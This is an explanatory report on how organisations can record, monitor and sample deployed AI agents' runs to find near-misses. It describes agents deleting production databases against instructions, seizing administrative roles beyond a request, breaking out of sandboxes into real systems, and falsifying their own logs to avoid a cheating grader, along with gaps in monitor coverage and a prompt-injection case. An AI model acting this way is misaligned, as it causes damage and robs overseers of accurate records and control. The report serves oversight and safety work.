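# Capturing near-misses from deployed AI agents when people can review only a small sample

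## What a near-miss is and what "reviewed" means

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out an instruction, often over many steps, by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Organisations now give agents far more work than their staff could read afterwards. Sometimes an agent comes close to doing damage but does none, which safety engineers call a near-miss. A near-miss exposes a weak point before it causes harm, whether or not near-misses of that kind predict accidents.

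In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent lists the largest directories, finds one whose name looks like an old backup, and issues a command to delete it. The directory actually holds the company's production database, which takes customers' orders. Before the command runs, a permission check compares it with a list of protected locations and blocks it. The agent clears some old log files instead and reports that it has finished. The engineer sees free space on the disk and moves on.

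That piece of work, from instruction to finish, is called a run. Its transcript is the stored record of the instructions, the tool calls, their results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. In this case, the attempted deletion may appear only in the transcript.

Real agents have done much the same. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists that event among 487 public records involving AI agents. The AI company Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents. One entry, mentioned in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, records an agent attempting migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database.

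### Where the boundaries run

A near-miss is an event in a run that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone or something stopped it or through luck. An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or unauthorised access. The Replit deletion was an incident. The constructed case is a near-miss because of the refusal, which is the only difference between the two cases.

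Most of what goes wrong in a run causes no harm and isn't a near-miss. Agents misread instructions, write code that fails its tests and look for files in the wrong place, and these are ordinary errors as long as they couldn't lead to harm. A severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) assigns 0 to a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code.

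Harmless refusals cause more trouble because they look the same as near-misses from the outside. If the directory really had been an old backup, the check would have refused the same command and written the same line in its log, even though nothing was at stake. Such refusals are common. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a setting named auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. When Anthropic ran that classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones, or roughly 40 actions. The classifier's faster first stage would have blocked 8.5% if used alone. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of near-misses. To tell them apart, someone has to work out what would have happened if the command had run, which depends on facts that may not appear in the refusal, such as what the directory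 held, what the agent's account had permission to do, and whether a working backup existed.

The definition of a near-miss does not depend on the agent's motive. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may misjudge what an action will affect, as in the database case. Someone may have planted hostile instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice at the time. Any of the four can lead to a near-miss, and the motive matters later, when someone has to decide what to fix.

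### What stopped the harm

Near-misses differ in what they reveal about an organisation's defences, and the difference depends mostly on what got in the way.

In the database case it was a technical control. Anthropic describes three actions that its classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing and the agent tried to take on a role with full administrative control. Events like these show that the control worked when it was needed, and that the agent's own judgement had already failed, leaving only the control to prevent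 the action. They are limited as evidence because a log of blocked actions contains only the control's successes. The full classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic had collected from its employees' sessions, and those roughly nine actions would not have appeared in a log of blocks.

Sometimes a person stops the action. If the engineer had seen a prompt asking for permission to delete the directory and clicked "no", the database would have survived because one person was paying attention at that moment. Such attention is scarce. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. It also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one prompt partway through each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after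 fifty or more earlier prompts, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so an engineer guarding a real database may well do better. Even so, a near-miss that a person caught is a reason to look for similar actions that other people approved.

An agent may also stop itself. It might open the directory before deleting it, recognise the database and leave it alone. This speaks well of the model, but the next run may go differently. Anthropic found a sharp illustration when it studied four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them, an internal research model, called off its attack once it realised that the systems were real. The researchers then re-ran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, and on most of the new paths it carried on attacking. They concluded that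 the original stop may have been a lucky outcome. (The case was an incident, since the model had already gained access, but the same doubt hangs over any near-miss that ends with the agent thinking better of it.)

In the last kind of near-miss, every defence fails and only luck prevents harm. For example, the deletion could have gone through but done no harm because another team had moved the database to a new server the night before, leaving a stale copy in the directory. With no refusal from a check and no customer complaint, reviewers would have no reason to open that run. Some real events may be of this kind. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found errors in the set-up of sandboxes, the walled-off environments in which it tests models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models had used those errors, but without compromising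 any outside system. An organisation that collects near-misses only from its refusal logs will never see this kind, which exposes the widest gap in its defences.

### How the definitions differ

Writers on AI incident reporting disagree about whether a near-miss is a kind of incident or something else. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", which includes near-misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also uses "incident" for both harm events and near-misses, and it places the near-miss in a sequence. A hazard is a condition in the system, a situation arises when that condition meets the outside world, and the situation leads to either a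 near-miss or a harm event. In the database case, the hazard is an agent that will delete a directory based on its name. The situation begins when the engineer sets the agent to work on the production server, and the refused command is the near-miss.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, and "AI hazard" for whatever "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes both terms and also reserves "incident" for events that cause harm. The OECD's "hazard" is much broader than a near-miss because it includes circumstances as well as events. For example, an account with too many permissions could qualify before any agent has used it. Most legal definitions of a reportable event require actual harm, but *Designing escalation criteria for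 international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules and the Basel II banking framework both use near-misses.

Companies also use the words loosely. Anthropic calls the three actions that auto mode blocked "incidents", and it uses the same word for the four cases in which its models broke into other people's systems.

The narrower usage is better for finding near-misses, so "incident" here always means that harm or unauthorised access occurred. The distinction between incidents and near-misses matters most when counting them. Kumar and colleagues mark harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. Their registry holds 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused realised harm. The registry's compilers warn that it is a selection of public disclosures and cannot yield failure rates. A deleted database is more likely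 to be included because it makes the news, whereas a refused deletion stays inside the company, if anyone there notices it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI, so an organisation that wants to know about its near-misses has to find them in its own runs.

### Recorded, machine-checked, read

Whether anyone learns of the refused deletion depends on what happened after the run. The company may have stored the transcript, a machine may have checked it, or a person may have read it. People use "reviewed" and "monitored" for any of these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as "any type of measurement". A figure for coverage, the share of all runs that gets a given treatment, therefore means little unless the reader knows which treatment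 it counts.

A monitor is an automated check, often another AI model, that reads runs and flags suspicious ones that may need human attention. People then triage the flagged runs, which means sorting them by urgency and deciding what each one was. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this arrangement at the leading AI companies, where monitors check internal agents' work after the agents have acted.

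A run can drop out of review at each step. At Anthropic, one employee's AI use went unlogged, and an agent working for that employee started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company found out through the deletion, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If the agent had only come close to deleting the jobs, there would have been no record to search.

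A transcript can be stored without a machine ever checking it. Between May 2025 and April 2026, outside contractors held about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while a misapplied setting kept the biological-weapons filters from running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting also switched off the logging of flags, so for eleven months the raw transcripts were kept but no flags reached a reviewer. These were chats, not agent runs, but agent transcripts can be stored and go unchecked in the same way.

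A machine check can also be very shallow. After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first pass looked only for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Anthropic's model Claude to review. This was a sensible way to find similar break-ins, but the other 98% of transcripts got only that first check, which could have missed an agent that tried to delete a database on its own server.

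The three kinds of coverage are separate, so a company can monitor nearly everything automatically while its staff read almost nothing. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had extended its automated after-the-fact monitoring to most forms of internal work by its frontier agents. But from February to July 2026, the period the risk report covers, the monitors and a filter for false alarms together passed only about 50 runs a week to researchers to read, according to ai.rud.is.

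An overall figure for machine monitoring can hide a type of work that is almost never checked. In the same account, one monitor checked every output that contained extended reasoning from the common agent set-ups. Another checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. Roughly half of the text from agent set-ups, measured in tokens (the small chunks in which models process text), reached this second monitor at some point. That doesn't mean half of the runs did, because one long run can contain more tokens than hundreds of short ones. These differences are a good reason for companies to report the monitored share separately for each type of deployment, as GovAI recommends.

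In an example with invented numbers, an organisation's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month. Of those runs, 200 contain one near-miss each, including the refused deletion of the production database. Staff have time to read 1,000 runs. Even if the organisation records every run and has a monitor check each one, its human coverage is still 0.1%.

If the staff pick their 1,000 runs at random, each near-miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked. On average, they will find 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 near-misses a month, or one every five months.

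## Recording agent runs so that near-misses leave a trace

Any method that finds more near-misses than random reading must search stored records, so it can find only what somebody chose to store. If the server in the database case logs only "command refused", nobody can later work out what the command would have deleted.

### What to store

The basic record is every tool call and its result, in order and in full. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging not only the model's inputs and outputs but also each part of the scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's prompts, passes its commands to tools and filters what comes back. If the model asked to delete one directory and faulty scaffolding passed on the name of another, a log of the model alone would contain a harmless command and no sign of the error.

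For each tool, Ezell and colleagues recommend storing what the agent attempted as well as what it completed. They also recommend recording how the agent got access (for example, through the user's credentials or an account it created itself), any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after the action. Access and state can change within days. If another team moves the database the following week, an investigator who then opens the directory will find a stale copy and conclude that nothing was at stake. So when the check refuses a command, it should save whatever staff will need to judge later whether the command could have done harm.

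Near-misses that end without a refusal need other log entries. When a person interrupts an agent, the log should record the action in progress. When a person or the agent undoes a change, the log should link the reversal to the original change, because otherwise a file that an agent deleted and an engineer restored ten minutes later will look untouched. Agents also hand work to other agents that they start, called sub-agents. The first agent's transcript may contain only the request it sent and the summary it got back, so each sub-agent needs its own full transcript that identifies the agent that started it.

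Investigators also need the exact versions of the model and scaffolding, with a log of changes to each. They can then group near-misses that share a version and run the agent again in the same conditions. The Decoder reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks developers for complete transcripts or for environments in which to reconstruct an incident.

The model's written reasoning, where available, helps explain a dangerous action. If the agent wrote that the directory looked like an old backup, it probably misjudged what it was deleting. If it wrote that the directory was in use and tried to delete it anyway, the cause was probably something other than that misjudgment. Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it can suggest a cause but cannot prove it.

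These entries have to fit together afterwards, but one run may involve an employee's laptop, the model provider's servers and a database server, each with its own log and clock. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the main difficulties in monitoring AI systems. A shared run identifier and a timestamp on every action solve much of this problem.

### Blocked actions as events

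A permission check may block an agent's dangerous command to a database on one server, but the same agent may be working on other servers where nobody has listed the database as a protected location. A monthly total of blocked actions doesn't include enough detail to find those cases. If the company records each refusal with the command, the rule that blocked it and the instruction that led to it, staff can search for similar commands that went through elsewhere.

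The entry should also link to the agent's next actions. After the refusal in the database case, the agent turned to old log files, which was harmless. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying another route to the same deletion is more worrying, and reviewers can tell the two apart only by seeing the sequence of actions.

Anthropic now treats some blocked actions in its own tests as serious events. In August 2026 it described a new classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

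Everyday work produces too many blocks to alert people to each one. Suppose each of the invented organisation's 1,000,000 monthly runs contains 20 checked actions, or 20 million a month. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would produce about 80,000 mistaken blocks a month alongside the 200 near-misses. Storing 80,000 short entries costs little, but nobody could respond to 80,000 alerts, so the organisation should log every block and alert people to very few of them.

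The log also has to keep working when the check stops. In the contractor case that The Next Web described, one setting turned off both the biological-weapons filters and the record of what they flagged. A log that records only flags will be empty whether the filter found nothing or never ran. Recording every decision, including decisions to allow an action, makes it possible to tell these cases apart, because a check that has stopped running produces no decisions at all.

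### Who can see what

Often no single party holds all of these records. The developer knows the model's version history and how it was trained, and can usually read its full reasoning. The developer also receives the text that passes through its servers, but may not be able to group that text into runs. For example, Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests to its public API into full sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Anthropic might therefore see a deletion command without the earlier steps that explain it, and it sees only what the agent's tools send back from the customer's server.

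The deployer can inspect the server and controls the accounts, permission checks, network logs and backups, so it can best judge whether the deletion would have done harm. But it may not be able to read the agent's actual reasoning, because developers try to stop competitors from training models on it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and paraphrases much of the text that the agent writes between tool calls. A deployer investigating the attempted deletion may therefore have only a paraphrase of the agent's reason for it.

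The user knows what the instruction meant, which accounts the agent could use and what software was on the machine. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these details, either in advance or when something goes wrong. But in the database case, the engineer never learned of the refusal, so they would have had no reason to volunteer anything.

People outside all three groups see much less, even when a case is public. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data, which Microsoft fixed. When Ezell and colleagues analysed the case from public advisories, they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. They would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning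 to find out.

An AI company that runs its own agents is both developer and deployer, so it avoids many of these barriers. IT Brief UK reported that in OpenAI's standard internal coding set-ups, the monitor receives the whole conversation, the model's reasoning, and the tool calls with their outputs. Much of the published evidence on coverage comes from such companies, and an ordinary deployer will probably see less than they do.

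### How long records last

Full transcripts are sensitive because they can contain passwords, source code and customers' personal details. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies redact logs in incident reports but keep complete ones for investigators for an extendable default period. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policy. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default.

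Anthropic has since begun to move towards 30-day storage for its most capable models, even for customers who had chosen zero storage. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is doing this because some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless, and it had caught several real attacks on customers only by comparing many requests over time. Near-misses that build up over several runs likewise show up only when the runs are compared. But customers in regulated industries may have chosen zero storage because of their own legal duties, and ai.rud.is expects some of them to leave.

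Thirty days is also a short time to keep records of an event that nobody has noticed. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search for break-ins had missed. It included an incident from January, which a 30-day limit would have erased about six months earlier. Keeping only flagged transcripts longer would not help, because nobody has flagged these runs. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage wherever harm is more likely or would be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases through a user's account, even if nothing has yet gone wrong. To preserve a trail while holding less private material, a deployer can also delete the full text on schedule and keep the short entries for refusals, interruptions and reversals for a year or more.

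### Gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 a METR staff member finished three weeks of testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code or any calls to sub-agents. The logic that sorted traffic by source could also mislabel some of it, making that traffic much less likely to be checked. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses METR found.

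A sub-agent deleted jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster. Anthropic believes that it meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) quotes the company's admission that its after-the-fact monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such clusters.

OpenAI reported a much smaller gap, with less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on that test. The reported figure covered coding work, not tests, so it could be accurate even though those monitors were off. Charnock and colleagues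 note that OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

Anthropic had a similar blind spot. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It acknowledged that its monitoring had missed tests, "third-party evaluations above all". According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the category of traffic where the monitor checked only 0.2% of the material. Cybersecurity tests often run with safeguards deliberately reduced, which makes them a poor choice for reduced record-keeping.

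Stored transcripts can also be incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and on a second record of the same events, the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to one another on an improvised message board. METR's investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents whose transcripts were collected were responsible for well over 95% of that activity, so much of the missing activity must have come from gaps within those transcripts. Some of the agents' working environments had reset during a run, and some transcripts ended early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual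 actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which the logged tool call differed from what the agent had done. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. These agents wrongly expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. An agent clearing disk space has no such reason to tamper, so the 7% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents falsify records in ordinary work. Still, these cases show that an agent should not be able to alter its own log. The machine that carries out a command should write the log entry and send it to storage that the agent's account cannot change.

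### Drawing up a coverage account

A monitoring system cannot count runs that never reach it. To find those runs, an organisation needs a coverage account, which compares its stored transcripts with a count of runs from another source.

Recording starts with a list of every place where agents run. Besides coding tools, the list should include scheduled jobs, customer-service systems, employees' laptops, test environments, and the systems of outside contractors and testers. Purchase records and access keys can reveal places that nobody mentioned. For each place, the list should show whether agents can start sub-agents and where the transcripts go. With such a list, Anthropic might have sooner found the transcripts that its first search missed.

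Staff then count the runs in each place from a source that does not depend on the logging system. The model provider's bill is the easiest, especially if each place has its own access key. Bills usually count tokens or requests instead of runs, and staff should then compare the tokens billed with the tokens in the stored transcripts. For models that run on the organisation's own hardware, staff can use the hardware's job records instead. Network logs also show connections that an agent was never supposed to make. A letter to Anthropic from Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone noticed unexpected outbound traffic from the test environments before 23 July 2026, and also raises the network logs.

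For the invented organisation, the comparison might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Where agents run | Runs, by independent count | Transcripts stored | Share stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company coding tool | 700,000 | 699,300 | 99.9% |
| Customer-service system | 250,000 | 245,000 | 98% |
| Scheduled jobs | 45,000 | 13,500 | 30% |
| Test environments | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All places | 1,000,000 | 957,800 | 95.8% |

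The organisation keeps no transcripts from its tests and fewer than a third from its scheduled jobs, although the overall share looks reassuring. If 20 of the month's 200 near-misses happened in the tests, reviewers could not find any of those 20, however they chose which transcripts to read. Further columns can show how many runs a monitor checked and how many a person read.

Matching totals do not prove that the transcripts are complete, so staff should also trace individual events, as METR did. They might randomly select 100 deletions made by agents' accounts from the database servers' own logs and look for each one in a transcript. If they find 90, the share of all such deletions that appear in transcripts is probably between about 83% and 94%. Even if they find all 100, as many as 3% of such deletions could be missing.

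Finally, staff can start a harmless run in each place, have it call a sub-agent where possible, and check that both transcripts arrive and that the monitor receives them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar test for outside evaluators, who would send agent traffic through the live monitoring system. They warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their set-ups. Staff can repeat the count when each monthly bill arrives, and should repeat the test run whenever someone introduces a new agent tool or changes the logging code.

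## Choosing which runs people read

The invented organisation's staff can read 1,000 of the month's 1,000,000 runs. They can use that time to find near-misses to fix or to measure how many there are, and the two aims often conflict. Staff should find more near-misses by reading the runs most likely to contain them, but they can estimate the total across all runs only if every run has a known chance above zero of being selected. The numbers below are again invented and, for simplicity, describe a case where every run has a transcript.

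### Random reading

In simple random sampling, every run has the same chance of selection. If p is the share of runs that contain a near-miss and staff read n runs, the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a single run contains no near-miss is 1 − p, and the chance that all n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the example, p is 200/1,000,000, or 0.0002, and n is 1,000, so the chance of finding at least one near-miss is 18%. In about four months out of five, the staff would read 1,000 runs and find none. They would need to read about 15,000 runs a month to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

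Staff can still put an upper limit on the rate after a month without finds, because a high rate would make a clean sample unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n reads is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this upper 95% limit the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might conclude that they never would. For the organisation, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3% of runs. A clean sample is therefore still consistent with 3,000 near-misses a month, fifteen times the true number.

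That 3,000 is an upper limit and shouldn't be used as a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and they recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known. Suppose the staff first think that 200 and 3,000 near-misses a month are equally likely. The chance of a clean sample is 82% if there are 200 and 5% if there are 3,000, so after a clean sample they should put the probability of 200 at about 94%.

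Financial auditors have used the same arithmetic for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US listed companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor who checks 60 items and finds no departures from a control may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate is above 5%. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3/60 is 5%. The size of the whole collection has almost no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the collection is very small. An organisation with only 100,000 runs a month would also need 1,000 clean reads to lower its limit to 0.3%, even though 0.3% of its runs is only 300.

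These formulas assume that a reader recognises every near-miss on the page. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many agent transcripts a person must read, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. A perfect reader needs just over 59, one who recognises 80% of flaws needs about 75, and one who recognises half needs just over 119. Multiplying p by the reader's recall corrects for missed near-misses. If the organisation's staff recognise 80% of the near-misses they read, their chance of finding at least one drops from 18% to 15%, and a sample in which they find none is consistent with up to 3,750 near-misses a month instead of 3,000.

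Random reading can find any kind of near-miss that leaves a trace in a transcript, including kinds that nobody has thought of, but it misses everything in runs without a transcript. Auditors have the same problem with bills that a company never entered in its books, and the PCAOB has them sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as later payments. An organisation with a full list of runs, for example from a job scheduler, should likewise sample from that list and not from the transcript store. If a selected run has no transcript, staff should record that and not quietly pick another.

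### Reading by stakes

Before reading a run, staff can usually find out from its log which tools the agent had, what its account was allowed to do and which data it touched. In stratified sampling, they use these facts to sort runs into groups, then draw a separate random sample from each. The PCAOB describes a version of this for auditors, who examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, divide the rest into fairly similar groups and sample those. A deployer might read every run in which an agent had administrator rights over the customer database, if there are only a few dozen, and sample the rest.

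In the example, suppose that 5% of runs involve production systems, payments or messages to outsiders, and that these high-stakes runs contain 160 of the 200 near-misses. The staff read 800 of the high-stakes runs and 200 of the others.

| | High-stakes runs | All other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the month | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Near-misses among them | 160 | 40 |
| Runs that staff read | 800 | 200 |
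| Average number of finds | 2.6 | 0.008 |
| Near-misses that each find represents | 62.5 | 4,750 |
| Upper limit if staff find none | about 190 | 14,250 |

The chance of finding at least one near-miss among the high-stakes runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0032)⁸⁰⁰, or 92%. In the same reading time, the staff find about thirteen times as many near-misses as they would by reading runs chosen at random.

The staff can still estimate the total if they weight each find by one over the chance that its run was selected. A high-stakes run had an 800 in 50,000 chance, or 1 in 62.5, so each find there represents 62.5 near-misses. Three finds there and none elsewhere give an estimate of about 190 near-misses for the month. Without the weights, the staff would see three finds in 1,000 reads and conclude that there were 3,000 near-misses.

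Researchers who study agent transcripts already use this correction. Mohl and colleagues wanted to know how well their automated checks worked, but flaws were rare, so they aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They then weighted each transcript by the size of its group divided by the number read from that group. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a study of agents on 300 tasks, sampled 80 runs for each combination of model and agent software, 20 with full marks and 60 without, and recorded each run's group and chance of selection. A deployer should record both on the day of the draw, because staff may be unable to reconstruct the chances if the groups later change.

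The organisation finds more near-misses this way but learns less about its ordinary runs. If reviewers read only 200 of the 950,000 ordinary runs and find no near-misses, that result is still consistent with up to 14,250 among them, far more than the 3,000 that a random sample with no finds allowed for all runs together. A single find among the 200 would add 4,750 to the estimate.

The method also depends on sorting the runs correctly. If the server in the database case is on a list of test machines, the attempted deletion goes into the group of ordinary runs and has a 1 in 4,750 chance of selection instead of 1 in 62.5. Perfect sorting isn't possible. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), which compares ways of finding errors in automated classifiers, points out that the ideal division would require knowing in advance which items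 are defective.

### Weighting by a risk score

Staff can distinguish runs more finely than two groups allow by giving each run its own risk score and making its chance of selection proportional to that score. The score might rise with each deletion command or each use of a production account, or it might come from a monitor. The weights work as before, so a near-miss found in a run that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 near-misses, and one found in a run that had a 1 in 2,000 chance counts as 2,000.

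A good score can greatly reduce the number of runs people need to read. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method, importance sampling, to estimate how often models produce harmful answers. For most of the test questions, 1,000 samples drawn this way gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. But the researchers were generating new answers and could steer the model towards harmful ones. A deployer can only choose among runs that have already happened, using a score that may be poor, and so shouldn't expect a tenfold reduction.

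The greatest danger is a score of zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which deals with models that very rarely fail, gives the condition for an unbiased estimate: every case that could fail must have some chance of selection. If the score ignores file deletions, and staff never read runs that score zero, the estimate will omit the near-miss in the database case. Scores just above zero are also a problem, because a run with a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection will almost never be read, but if it is read and contains a near-miss, it adds 100,000 to the month's estimate.

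*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* addresses this problem by mixing the weighted draw with a plain random one. If the organisation picks 800 runs by score and 200 at random from the full million, every run has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection, so each near-miss that reviewers find counts for at most 5,000 near-misses.

Some useful scores take very little computation. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) selects runs using signs such as a failed action, an agent stuck in a loop, or a user losing interest, none of which requires another AI model to read the run. On a standard test of agents that use tools, annotators judged 82% of the runs chosen this way to be informative, compared with 74% for a simpler filter and 54% for random choice. But more than half of the random runs were already informative, whereas only 1 in 5,000 of the organisation's runs contains a near-miss, so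 the study does not show how well such signs pick out something that rare. An agent that confidently deletes the wrong directory at the first attempt would show none of these three signs.

### Reading after a refusal, an interruption or a reversal

Staff can also start from log entries for refused permissions, user interruptions and undone changes. These entries lead to near-misses that someone or something stopped, but not to those that were harmless only by luck.

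The organisation has about 80,000 mistaken blocks a month, too many for staff to read. Suppose each is in a different run, and that 120 of the 200 near-misses also ended in a block. If staff read 1,000 of these runs at random, they would find 1.5 near-misses on average, about half as many as they would find by reading 1,000 high-stakes runs.

Combining the two methods works much better than using either alone. If mistaken blocks are as common in high-stakes runs as elsewhere, 4,000 of them fall in the 5% of runs that are high-stakes. If blocks stopped the same share of near-misses everywhere, they stopped 96 of the 160 in high-stakes runs. Staff who read 1,000 of these 4,096 blocked runs would find about 23 near-misses. Real blocks will not be spread so evenly, since a classifier may well make more mistakes around production systems. Even so, a block in a high-stakes run is probably the best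 reason to open a transcript.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that reading a few turns before and after a moment of interest, for example five on each side, can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. For a refused deletion, those turns may show why the agent chose the directory and what it did next. For tests of agents, Dubois and colleagues also suggest several other triggers for review, including tool errors, runs that nearly reached their step limit, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent took an unintended shortcut.

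People who read only the runs that set off a trigger cannot use them to estimate the overall rate of near-misses. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, allows auditors to select items that are "suspicious, unusual, or particularly risk-prone", but it does not count this as sampling, and auditors may not project the results to the other items. If staff read a random sample of the runs with refusals, they can estimate how many near-misses those runs contain, but they learn nothing about the 80 near-misses in the other runs.

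There may be many near-misses in runs that look perfectly normal. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers gave 150 programming tasks to several agent systems and put the results through a series of checks. They classed code that failed the early checks as an explicit failure. Then they reviewed other suspicious cases by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures. A reader who opened only the explicit failures would have missed all of them. (The researchers chose the tasks deliberately, partly to follow up patterns from earlier rounds, so the 170 cases say little about how common silent failures are.)

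Dubois and colleagues ran into a milder form of the problem when they looked for agents that had refused a task. They found a few cases by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but when they read transcripts themselves, they found clear refusals that used none of the obvious words. An organisation that reads only runs with known signs of trouble will keep learning about those signs, and it may take the growing number of cases it finds as evidence that it is looking in the right place.

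### Reading what users complain about

Complaints are easy to collect, and there are usually few enough to read them all. They can reveal problems that don't appear in any log, such as an agent that stayed within its permissions but misunderstood what the user wanted. They are also a good way to hear about incidents, because people who have lost something have a reason to complain.

User reports are a poor way to hear about near-misses, because many users, like the engineer in the database case, never learn that anything happened. Rao and colleagues note that even users who notice a problem may not report it if doing so takes too much effort or if they don't know that they can. A participant in the workshops behind the NIST report also warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy.

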